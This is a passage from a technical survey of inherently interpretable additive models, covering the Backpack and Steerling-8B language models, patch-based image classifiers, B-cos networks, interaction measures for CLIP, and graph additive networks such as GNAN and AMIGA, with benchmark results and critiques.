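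The seriousness of this problem depends on how much text the language model reads, not on the model's size. If a term depends only on the patient's age, a list of about a hundred ages and their scores describes it completely, however complicated the network behind it. The short answers in the rewritten notes can be listed almost as completely. The paper plots the score for each common answer, and the plots show that risk rises with age and is higher for patients who are "Unresponsive" than for those who are "Awake and alert". They also show that the model wrongly gives different risks to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing. Because no other answer can alter these scores, the error affects every patient whose record uses either phrase. With an ordinary classifier, comparing the two phrases in one note would show their effect only for that note.

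For a long section, the objection holds. Nobody can list all possible accounts of a patient's present illness, and the additive form does not show how the facts within one account combine. A surrogate fitted to that section alone would have fewer interactions to explain than one fitted to the whole note, but it would bring back the problems of masking. For long sections, CALM can prove only where in the note a risk score came from.

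The paper measures a section's influence by its average absolute score. By this measure, Present Illness and Allergies matter most in the admission notes. Allergies are a surprising predictor of death, and they may rank highly because the scores are not centred. If a section scored +2 for every patient, its influence would be 2, although moving that amount into the constant would change no prediction. Neural additive models avoid this by centring each curve after training.

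Another limitation the paper lists is that CALM offers no way to correct a fault once someone finds it. A hospital could drop a section's term, but it couldn't easily change how the language model reads "RA".

### Sums over word senses

Some language models make the opposite choice and keep the terms readable while leaving their weights to a black box. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word in the vocabulary 16 fixed vectors, called sense vectors. To predict the word after position $i$, a Backpack adds up the sense vectors $C(x_j)_\ell$ of all the words so far:

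$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

A linear function of $o_i$ then scores every possible next word. A full transformer takes the text as input and computes the weights $\alpha$, which are never negative. Because the scoring is linear, each sense vector corresponds to a list of scores over the vocabulary that is the same for all texts, so a reader only has to inspect it once. For "science", one sense vector gives high scores to "fiction" and "denial", and another gives high scores to "replication" and "citation".

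The largest Backpack, with 170 million parameters, had a perplexity of 20.1, compared with 20.2 for a transformer with 124 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The Backpack did better than the transformer on a test of long-distance dependencies but worse on a grammar test, scoring 76.3% against the transformer's 81.9%. Backpacks needed several senses per word. In smaller models trained for less time, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense to 26.0 with 16.

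The fixed terms also make editing possible. For many names of professions, such as "nurse" and "CEO", the tenth sense carries the gender stereotype. Hewitt and colleagues measured bias by dividing the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so an unbiased model scores 1. Removing the tenth sense reduced the ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best amount to remove for each profession reduced it to 2.16. In the ordinary transformer, removing a gender direction from the words' input vectors reduced the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. The edit to the Backpack applies in every context, scaled by the weight $\alpha$, but the network that computes the weights still takes "nurse" as input, so some bias can remain in that network or in the other 15 senses.

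Hewitt and colleagues state that a Backpack is not an additive model of its words, because each weight depends on the whole text. They also say that it is not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is. Like the neural additive experts, a Backpack combines context-free terms with weights that depend on the whole input. This lets it handle negation, which a plain sum of word terms cannot. In "not good", the network can move weight from a sense of "good" that predicts praise to one that predicts criticism, if such a sense exists. The weights cannot be negative, so the network cannot turn praise into criticism by reversing the sign of a sense. A reader can see that the weight moved, but explaining why requires analyzing the transformer that computed it.

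### Sums over concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, draws its boundary just before the output. Its attention mixes words through all the layers, and the model is additive only in the concepts that it computes from the result. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, describes about 33,000 "known" concepts with human-readable labels and about 100,000 "discovered" ones that the model learned by itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the details. From the last hidden state $h$, small networks compute how active each concept is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each concept has a learned vector, and the model adds up these vectors, weighted by activity:

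$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the sum for the known concepts, $\hat{u}$ the sum for the discovered ones and $\varepsilon$ the residual. The score of each possible output token is a linear function of $\bar{h}$, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept and one from the residual.

The split would be exact even if the concept vectors were random, because the residual is whatever the concepts leave over, which makes $\bar{h}$ equal $h$ in normal use. Exactness therefore doesn't show that the concepts capture much of $h$. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the design as cutting the direct path from the hidden state to the output, but the residual reopens that path, so it matters how much passes through it. During training, Guide Labs randomly drops the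 residual to reduce the model's dependence on it.

Guide Labs reports that the concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to each token's score. This measure can mislead because it adds up the absolute sizes of the known, discovered and residual parts. If the known concepts contributed +10, the discovered ones −10 and the residual +1, the concepts' share would be 95%, although the whole net score came from the residual. A training penalty on overlap between the two kinds of concept makes such cancellation less likely. Better evidence is that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. However, both results count known and discovered concepts together, and the discovered ones have no labels.

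A label may also fail to describe what its concept does. Annotations record only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, and training to predict words can push extra information into the concept's activity. Guide Labs counters this "leakage" by replacing the predicted activities with the annotated ones for part of the training. A forum post on the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a related worry that training activities to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This worry is reasonable for the many layers before the final step, where the model computes what to write, but it is too strong for the final step itself, because every active concept there shifts the scores unless its vector has no effect on them.

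The loss in accuracy is moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, according to the release announcement, but both of those models were old by 2026.

Removing a concept from the model takes more than subtracting its contribution, which lowers the scores of related words but also raises those of words whose scores the concept had reduced. Subtracting a concept about publishing, for example, promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", so Guide Labs subtracts only the positive part. To strengthen a concept, it adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at several earlier layers, where the effect is no longer a simple sum.

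*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether such edits can fix mistakes. It set the activities of Steerling-8B's known concepts to chosen values, and tried other methods on an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It concludes that methods of this kind cannot correct a language model's errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. The additive step shows which concepts raised the score of a wrong word, but the mistake may lie in the earlier layers that activated those concepts.

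## Additive models and patch interactions for images

Papers on image recognition describe three kinds of model as sums. BagNets score each small patch of an image separately and add up the scores. Neural Basis Models add up functions of named concepts such as "orange legs", so they are additive in the concepts but not in the image. B-cos networks add up pixel values, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the whole image, so they are not additive models.

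### Scoring each patch alone

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNets from ResNet-50. They replaced many of its 3 by 3 convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions, with 1 by 1 convolutions, so that each feature in the last layer depends only on a small square of the image. A linear classifier gives every square a score for each class, and the network averages these scores over the image. The same function scores every square, regardless of its position.

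On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, BagNets had the correct label among their top five guesses for 87.6% of images with squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each covering about 2% of the image, and for 80.5% with 17-pixel squares. VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, reached 90.1%, so excluding longer-range interactions lowers accuracy by 2.5 points relative to that network, and by more relative to stronger ones. The gap in the bird experiment was far larger, perhaps because bird species are harder to tell apart and because top-five scoring counts an answer as correct even when the right label isn't ranked first. BagNets were also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second against 570.

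The patch scores make some mistakes easy to understand. A BagNet labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like an apple. It also recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the photograph.

Medical images may need even less exchange between patches. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) divides a 512×512-pixel chest X-ray into 64 patches, classifies each one separately and averages the results. It matched EfficientNetV2-S, a network that processes the whole X-ray at once, on every condition except pneumonia.

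### Additive multiple-instance learning

A pathology slide can contain billions of pixels but have a single label, such as "malignant". Multiple-instance learning treats the slide as a bag of patches and trains on the bag's label. In the usual version, a network turns patch $i$ into a vector $h_i$, an attention step gives it a weight $\alpha_i$, and a perceptron $\psi$ classifies the weighted sum. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, changed the order of the last two operations:

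$$\psi\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i \psi(\alpha_i h_i)$$

Each patch now has its own positive or negative score for each class. The table gives the AUC for detecting breast cancer metastases (Camelyon16) and for distinguishing subtypes of lung and kidney cancer.

| Model | Camelyon16 | Lung | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.707 | 0.925 | 0.980 |
| Plain average, additive | 0.687 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
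| Attention | 0.750 | 0.946 | 0.978 |
| Attention, additive | 0.846 | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| TransMIL (a transformer) | 0.775 | 0.932 | 0.983 |
| TransMIL, additive | 0.844 | 0.934 | 0.986 |

Javed and colleagues conclude that the additive form does not reduce accuracy. However, the versions that best support this do not score each patch independently, because their attention weights come from a softmax over all the patches. TransMIL also mixes information across patches before scoring them. Only plain averaging avoids interaction between patches, and with it the additive form lowers the AUC on all three datasets, though by 0.02 at most. On Camelyon16, removing attention lowers the AUC much more, from 0.846 with additive attention to at best 0.687 without interaction. Tumours in that dataset often fill less than 1% of the slide, so a plain average dilutes them.

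Javed and colleagues also prove that a patch's score is proportional to its Shapley value. For the attention version, this can hold only if the attention weights stay fixed when a patch is removed, but the actual model recomputes them.

The scores are still more useful than attention weights, which have no sign and aren't specific to a class. Maps of the additive scores had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.42 when compared with a pathologist's outlines of the tumours, while attention maps from the same model had 0.36. In one misclassified kidney slide, the scores showed that the error came from adrenal tissue, which the model had mistaken for a rare cancer subtype.

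*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) still counted Additive MIL as one of only two inherently interpretable models for whole slides. The paper objects that heatmaps give end users limited insight. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but a pathologist also wants to know what the model found there.

### Sums over named concepts

Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, first turn an image into a list of concept scores and then fit an additive model to the list. A neural additive model would need a separate network for every concept. The Neural Basis Model has one small network with a single input and $B$ outputs, called basis functions, and builds every shape function from them:

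$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{ik}\, h_k(x_i)$$

If the basis functions were $x$ and $x^2$, for example, one concept could have the curve $2x$ and another $x - x^2$, and the model would store only two coefficients for each. In practice the basis functions are learned, and $B$ is 100. For 278 concepts, separate networks of the standard size need about 1.8 million parameters, while the shared network and its coefficients need about 91,000, excluding the weights for each class. Sharing also makes the curves more stable. Over 100 training runs on the California housing data, the curves had an average standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.99 for separate networks.

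The concepts come from human annotators, who marked 15 body parts in photographs from CUB, a bird dataset, and labelled their attributes, such as "striped wings" and "needle-shaped beak". Radenovic and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of 278 attributes on the features of a ResNet-50, and used each classifier's highest score anywhere in the image. They used the same classifiers for iNaturalist Birds, which has no such labels. The curves are exact functions of these scores, but the score for "orange legs" may depend partly on the background.

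Pairs of concepts share basis functions in the same way, with 200 functions of two inputs. *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) replaces the basis network with a polynomial. Its model, SPAM, squares weighted sums of the concepts. Since $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ contains $2x_1x_2$, each square covers all the pairs in its sum. With 278 concepts and 200 species, a separate weight for each of the 38,503 pairs in each species would require 7.7 million weights. SPAM with 800 squares needs about 380,000 numbers for its pair terms, because all the species share the same squares and only the weights on those squares differ between species.

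The table gives accuracy for the two bird datasets, with 200 and 1,486 species, and mean average precision for a private dataset of household objects.

| Model on the concept scores | CUB | iNaturalist Birds | Household objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.5% | 39.3% | 0.192 |
| Neural Basis Model | 76.8% | 42.3% | 0.217 |
| Neural Basis Model with pairs | 77.7% | 46.8% | 0.238 |
| SPAM with pairs | 77.9% | 46.1% | 0.236 |
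| Multilayer perceptron | 76.8% | 45.8% | 0.238 |

A model that uses only single concepts matches the perceptron's accuracy on CUB but trails it by 3.6 points on iNaturalist Birds, where adding pairs of concepts raises accuracy above the perceptron's. The perceptron takes the same concept scores as input, so these results don't show how much converting images to concepts reduces accuracy.

Dubey and colleagues found that 6% of the possible pairs were enough for competitive accuracy on CUB. That still leaves about 2,300 pairs, so a reader can look only at the largest terms for one image. In a user study, people saw the seven largest terms and guessed which of two species the model had predicted. They were right 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with a linear model and 65% with LIME explanations of a neural network, compared with 50% for random guessing. Longer explanations made them less accurate.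 Radenovic and colleagues did not try to select pairs, but *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* has since added selection to models of this kind.

An earlier pathology method relied on hand-crafted statistics about cell nuclei and was affected by errors in the program that classified the nuclei. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) instead learns its concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each patch's features as a few active components. This removes the need to define concepts in advance, but a person still has to interpret the components.

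### B-cos networks and weights that change with the image

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the weighted sum in each unit of a network with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights and falls towards 0 as they diverge, so a unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. For a given image, the cosine is just a number that rescales the weights. Each layer is then a matrix multiplication, and the product of all the matrices gives $f(x) = W(x)\,x$. Multiplying each pixel by its weight gives contributions that add up exactly to the output.

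In this example, a single unit has $B = 2$ and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the image has two patches with values 3 and 4. Hiding a patch sets its value to 0.

| Visible patches | Cosine | Contribution of patch 1 | Contribution of patch 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 1.80 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Patch 1 | 0.6 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Patch 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Neither | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

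The contributions add up to the output in every row. But hiding patch 2 lowers the contribution of patch 1 from 1.80 to 1.08, even though patch 1 still has the value 3. In an additive model, a patch with that value would always make the same contribution. The four-value test for additivity gives a nonzero result, $5 - 1.08 - 2.56 + 0 = 1.36$, so the patches interact.

Exact reconstruction is easy when the weights can depend on the whole input. The product $x_1x_2$, a pure interaction, can be written as $x_1$ with a weight of $x_2$, as $x_2$ with a weight of $x_1$, or as the sum of half of each. All three are exact but credit the patches differently. As *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out, ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting, but their weights generally don't have the same meaning. The case for B-cos explanations rests on the alignment of the weights with the input rather than on exactness.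 A B-cos network can produce a large output only if its weights line up with the input, so training makes the weights for a class look like the object when drawn as an image.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended the method to transformers. Attention fits the scheme because, once the attention weights are known, its output is a weighted sum of the tokens. These are the ImageNet accuracies after 90 passes through the training data:

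| Network | B-cos version | Change from the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| Vision transformer, small | 69.2% | −5.2 |
| Vision transformer, base | 74.4% | −0.9 |
| Vision transformer, large | 75.1% | −0.7 |
| Base, with four convolutional layers first | 77.1% | +0.3 |

The loss is small for large models. But a vision transformer adds a position code to each patch, and part of the output comes from these codes, so the pixel contributions no longer add up to the whole output. The convolutional versions avoid this because they have no added constants. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) gives the same reason for removing constants in networks that generate images. Even without added constants, some of the classifiers learned to use the edges of the image as a constant that raised the score of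 every class. The contribution maps showed this correctly but were harder to read as a result.

To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues joined several images into a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to a class fell on the image of that class. On grids of nine images, the B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%, while integrated gradients, a standard explanation method, scored 57.5% on the same network. The base transformer scored 74.6% on grids of four, where spreading the contributions evenly would give 25%. These results show that the maps find the right object, but the test doesn't measure how the contribution of one part of an object changes when another part is removed.

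### Measuring interactions between patches

For an ordinary network, we have to mask patches to test whether they interact. Brendel and Bethge replaced separated patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. They then correlated the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. But a correlation can miss interactions. If the joint effect were always half the sum, the correlation would be perfect even though the patches were redundant.

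*Screening Is Effective for Visual Recognition* (2026) uses the term "patch interaction" more loosely, for maps of attention weights. These maps show how much one patch draws on another inside a layer, but not how the two jointly affect the output.

Most recent work on measured interactions concerns models such as CLIP, which turn an image and a caption into one vector each and compare them by their cosine. Suppose for simplicity that each vector is a plain sum over patches or words and that the comparison is a dot product. The score is then

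$$\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_j v_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} u_i \cdot v_j$$

which has a term for every patch-word pair and no single-input terms. Let a dog patch match the word "dog" with a product of 1, let a cat patch match "cat" in the same way, and let the other products be 0. The total is 2, and all four inputs have a Shapley value of 0.5. These values would be the same if the dog patch matched "cat" and the cat patch matched "dog". Real encoders also mix patches with each other and words with each other, which adds further interactions.

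*MultiSHAP* (2025) scores pairs of image patches and words with the Shapley interaction index. It runs the four-value test on each pair with different sets of the other inputs visible, then averages the results, giving every set size equal weight. A positive score indicates synergy, and a negative score indicates conflict or redundancy.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses a different index, the weighted Banzhaf interaction, in its method, FIxLIP. The method makes each patch and word visible independently with probability $p$ and fits a surrogate to the model's scores by least squares. The surrogate has a constant, a term for each input and a term for each pair, and the fitted pair terms are the weighted Banzhaf interactions. Setting $p$ to 0.7 keeps most of the input visible, which reduces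 the problem of judging a model on half-hidden inputs. The surrogate did better with $p = 0.7$ when less than half of the input was missing, and with $p = 0.3$ when more was missing.

FIxLIP chooses independently whether each input is visible, so it can mask images and captions separately. A thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions need only 2,000 passes through the encoders but give a million scores. This made model inference over 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. Each masked image appears in a thousand scores, so the scores are not independent, but Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the fitting error is still unbiased. The number of terms is a harder limit, since 196 patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. For larger inputs, they therefore first select the 72 most important tokens or keep only patch-word pairs.

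The main test used images made by combining four others, with captions that named one to four of the objects, and measured what share of the total score had the right sign in the right place. Random scores would get 0.25.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single-input scores) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (patch-word pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
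| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Methods that score each input separately are almost certain to fail here, because a patch's score can't show which word it matches. XCLIP, which scores only patch-word pairs, does best with several objects. It did worse than FIxLIP when the researchers inserted or deleted tokens in order of importance, probably because it leaves out the effects of single inputs and of pairs within the image or the caption. The choice between Banzhaf and Shapley interactions hardly matters in this test. FIxLIP also revealed a correct answer reached for the wrong reason. In a picture of a doll, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" to a patch containing the printed word "dollar".

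The fit got worse for models with more tokens. Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, found the same problem with radiology captions. The tokenizer splits "saddle embolus" into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", so they used a grammar parser to group tokens into phrases and masked whole phrases. On short captions, the median adjusted $R^2$, which penalises extra terms, rose above 0.7. On captions of more than 30 words, the token-level fit fell below zero for two examples, but the phrase-level fit did not. However, some of the gain comes from an easier task, because masking whole phrases creates fewer and less strange inputs to predict. On long captions, single tokens did slightly better than phrases in the insertion and deletion test.

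Newer work, such as the successor to ProxySPEX from Thies and colleagues, mainly improves the estimates of interactions. *Finite Interaction Lens* (2026) addresses rounding error. An interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting four outputs, and in bfloat16, a common low-precision format, outputs near 20 are rounded to the nearest 0.125. The four rounding errors can add up to 0.25, which is larger than many interactions. The paper's method cancels errors that the four calculations share, which improved the estimates on 16 families of synthetic tests and in two small studies of natural images.

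### Objects recognised only from their parts together

Suppose a classifier gives "bicycle" a score of 1 when a wheel, the frame and the saddle are all visible, and 0 otherwise. If each part is visible half the time, these are the best approximations by a sum of single-part terms and by a sum that also has pairs:

| Parts visible | Classifier | Single parts | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
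| One | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Two | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Three | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The heatmap of single parts gives each part 0.25, so it highlights the right places. A classifier that simply added 0.25 for each part would produce the same heatmap, so the heatmap can't show that this classifier recognises the bicycle only when all three parts are present. The pair terms are 0.5 each, which shows that the parts depend on each other, but a triple term is needed to reproduce the classifier exactly.

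Yet the sum of single parts can still classify correctly, because any threshold between 0.25 and 0.5 separates complete bicycles from incomplete ones. BagNets' high accuracy therefore shows that counting local evidence gives the right answer for most ImageNet photographs, not that objects lack joint structure. The count fails on unusual images. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one. When they scrambled images to keep local textures but destroy overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, so ordinary networks can also depend heavily on local evidence.

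A B-cos network can represent the rule that a wheel counts toward "bicycle" only when the frame is present, since its weights can change when a part is missing. But its map for the complete photograph shows only how much each part contributed to that photograph's score. To find out whether the network follows the rule, we have to hide the frame and run the network again.

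## Additive networks for graphs

In a graph network, as in the image models, the effect of one part can depend on its surroundings, which are determined by the edges. Take a path of three nodes, each with one attribute that is 0 or 1. In a round of message passing, the middle node could add up its neighbours' attributes and compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 - 1)$, which equals $x_1x_3$. Node 1's attribute then matters only if $x_3 = 1$ and both edges exist. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, point out that after several rounds no closed formula gives a single node's contribution.

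Message passing mixes the contributions of different nodes because it adds up the nodes before applying a nonlinear function. An additive graph network can reverse this order, much as Additive MIL does for image patches. The network applies a nonlinear function to each attribute of each node separately, then adds up the results with weights that depend on the graph.

### The Graph Neural Additive Network

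Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, introduced the first model of this kind, GNAN. It learns one shape function $f_k$ for each attribute $k$ and one function $\rho$ of distance, all of them small neural networks with a single input. The representation of node $i$ has one entry for each attribute:

$$h_{ik} = \sum_{j} \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\; \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right) f_k(x_{jk})$$

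Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of nodes at that distance from $i$. Dividing by $n_{ij}$ stops a large, distant neighbourhood from outweighing a small, close one. To predict a property of the whole graph, GNAN sums all the entries of all the nodes and applies the inverse link function.

Suppose the three-node path has distance weights of 1 for a node itself, 0.5 for a neighbour and 0 for any node further away. Node 1 has an attribute score of 1, and the other two nodes have scores of 0. Each row of the table lists the weights applied to the three scores for one node.

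| Receiving node | Weight on node 1 | Weight on node 2 | Weight on node 3 | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Node 2 has two neighbours, so each gets half of the 0.5. The prediction before the link function is 1.25. The bottom row shows that a middle node counts for more than an end node, so GNAN can tell apart some molecules made of the same atoms. If we leave out the hydrogens, ethanol is the path C–C–O and dimethyl ether is C–O–C. With a score of 1 for oxygen and 0 for carbon, ethanol gets 1.25 and dimethyl ether gets 2.

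For a fixed graph, GNAN is an additive model of the attributes, but it is not additive in the nodes and edges because every weight depends on the shape of the graph. In the example, nodes 2 and 3 both have an attribute score of zero, yet deleting node 2 lowers the prediction from 1.25 to 1 (assuming that unconnected nodes also get a weight of 0), and deleting node 3 instead raises it to 1.5.

### Reading the Mutagenicity model

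Mutagenicity is a dataset of 4,337 molecules, each labelled by whether it causes mutations. Each atom's only attribute is its type, one of 14, so the whole GNAN model can be drawn as one curve for distance and 14 bars for the atom types, plus a bias of −5.67. The curve falls with distance. Calcium, sodium and lithium raise the predicted risk, while nitrogen and phosphorus lower it slightly. A heatmap of each bar multiplied by each distance weight shows what each atom type contributes at each distance.

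The bias is the sum of what the 14 shape functions return when an atom is not of their type, so GNAN's formula includes it once for every atom, multiplied by that atom's weight. In the three-node path the weights add up to 4.5, and the bias would contribute −25.5. Adding an atom can therefore change the prediction even when the bar for its type is near zero. It is safer to use the bars to compare two types of atom in the same place.

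The bar for nitrogen is surprising because nitro groups (a nitrogen with two oxygens) are a known cause of mutations, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues themselves show a molecule in which the nitro group is important. Two later additive models trained on the same dataset associate nitrogen with mutagenic molecules. The labels may explain the disagreement. In this dataset, label 1 means *non*-mutagenic, so anyone who took it to mean mutagenic would read every bar backwards.

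Two additive models also disagree on PubMed, a network of papers about diabetes. In GNAN, the word "children" counts against a paper being about type 1 diabetes. In a later model, G-NAMRFF, it counts in favour, which makes sense because type 1 often begins in childhood. Each model's curves describe that model exactly, but at most one set can be a good guide to how the word relates to type 1 diabetes in the papers.

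### Filtering before the curve

Reddy, Saketh and Chandran (2025) introduce G-NAMRFF in *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features*. They object that GNAN needs a deep network for every attribute and the distance between every pair of nodes. Their model first smooths each attribute over the graph, using a filter with one learned coefficient for each number of steps along the graph. It then applies one curve per attribute to the smoothed values. Each curve is a weighted sum of fixed, random cosine waves, and training adjusts only the weights. With 100 attributes, the model has about 10,000 parameters, which they estimate is 168 times fewer than GNAN. G-NAMRFF also trained on a large network of shop products, where GNAN ran out of memory.

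The drawback of this saving is that G-NAMRFF is additive in attributes but not in nodes, because the filter adds up nodes before the curve is applied. If the filter gives the middle node of a path the sum $x_1 + x_3$, a suitable curve can turn it into the product $x_1x_3$, as in ordinary message passing. The summing also means that the horizontal axis of the nitrogen curve shows a weighted mixture of the nitrogen around an atom, rather than whether that atom is nitrogen.

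### Three criticisms of GNAN

In *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) argue that GNAN's node scores are blurred, that distances miss important structure, and that GNAN fuses the effects of attributes and distance.

They compute a node's importance by adding up the entries of its representation. In the three-node path this gives 1, 0.25 and 0, so node 2 gets credit for an attribute that only node 1 has. But this isn't GNAN's formula. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues warn that a node's representation also carries the influence of other nodes, and they credit the source of each contribution instead:

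$$\sum_{i} \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\; \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right) \sum_k f_k(x_{jk})$$

This sums a column of weights in the table rather than a row, and it assigns all 1.25 to node 1 and nothing to the other two nodes. The text introduces the formula as the contribution of node $i$, although it gives the contribution of node $j$, and this slip may have caused the misreading. The criticism of blurred scores is therefore wrong about GNAN as published, but it applies to one of GNAN's successors.

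The criticism about structure is correct. In the graph $K_{3,3}$, six nodes are split into two groups of three, and each node is joined to all three nodes in the other group. A triangular prism also has six nodes, and consists of two triangles with each corner joined to its counterpart. In both graphs, every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance two, so every node has the same total weight. GNAN must therefore give both graphs the same score for any attributes assigned to the six nodes, even though only the prism contains triangles. Ordinary message passing also fails to distinguish the graphs when all the nodes have the same attributes, but it can use differences between attributes, which GNAN cannot do here.

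The last criticism concerns the product of $\rho$ and $f_k$. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 3 + x$ and $\rho(u) = 2 + u$, whose product is

$$6 + 2x + 3u + xu$$

This contains a constant, an effect of the attribute, an effect of distance and an interaction, but the two plotted curves show none of them separately. Doubling $f$ and halving $\rho$, or multiplying both by −1, also changes both plots without changing any prediction, so neither the height nor the sign of a bar has meaning by itself. GNAN's heatmap avoids this problem because it shows the product, which rescaling doesn't affect, but it doesn't separate the interaction from the effects of the attribute and distance.

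### AMIGA's motifs and channels

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues propose a model called AMIGA, short for Attribute-Motif Interaction Graph Additive model. It describes structure by motifs, small patterns of connected nodes that recur in the data, and finds them before training:

1. It counts how often each of the 29 possible connected patterns of three to five nodes occurs in the training graphs, ignoring the attributes of the nodes.
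2. It rewires every training graph at random 500 times, keeping the number of neighbours of each node, and counts the patterns again.
3. It keeps the patterns that are significantly more common in the real graphs, after a correction for testing 29 patterns at once.
4. For each node, it counts how many occurrences of each remaining motif contain that node, then takes logarithms and puts the counts on a common scale.

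This leaves four motifs for the Mutagenicity dataset and 21 for PROTEINS. Counting at this size takes only 2.5 seconds for the largest dataset, which has more than 91,000 training molecules.

A node $v$ with attributes $x_v$ and motif counts $c_v$ then contributes to the score of the graph through three channels:

$$s(G) = \beta_0 + \sum_v \big[\,F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v)\,\big]$$

$F$ is the attribute channel, $S$ the structural channel and the product $AB$ the interaction channel. Each of the four functions is a sum of curves, each with one input. Multiplying out $AB$ gives a term for every pair of attribute and motif, but the model learns only one curve per attribute and one per motif for these terms. This limits the interactions it can represent. For example, if bromine interacts twice as strongly as fluorine with one motif, it must do so with every motif.

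For example, one molecule from the Mutagenicity dataset contains a nitrogen atom, whose type contributes −0.40 to the score, and three bromine atoms. Each bromine contributes −0.87 in total, of which −0.64 comes from its interaction with one motif. Over the whole molecule, the attribute channel contributes −0.70, the structural channel 0.12 and the interaction channel −2.25. Adding the constant of 0.67 gives a score of −2.16. Positive scores mean non-mutagenic here, so the predicted probability that the molecule is mutagenic is about 90%.

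Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether training finds the right channels, using 2,000 random graphs with 12 nodes each. The target was the sum of a sine curve in one attribute, an effect of three-node paths, and an interaction between another attribute and triangles. From the graph totals alone, AMIGA recovered all three effects at each node with small errors and left the absent effects near zero. However, the researchers had given it the right two motifs, so the test did not cover the search for motifs.

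### What the centring theorem guarantees

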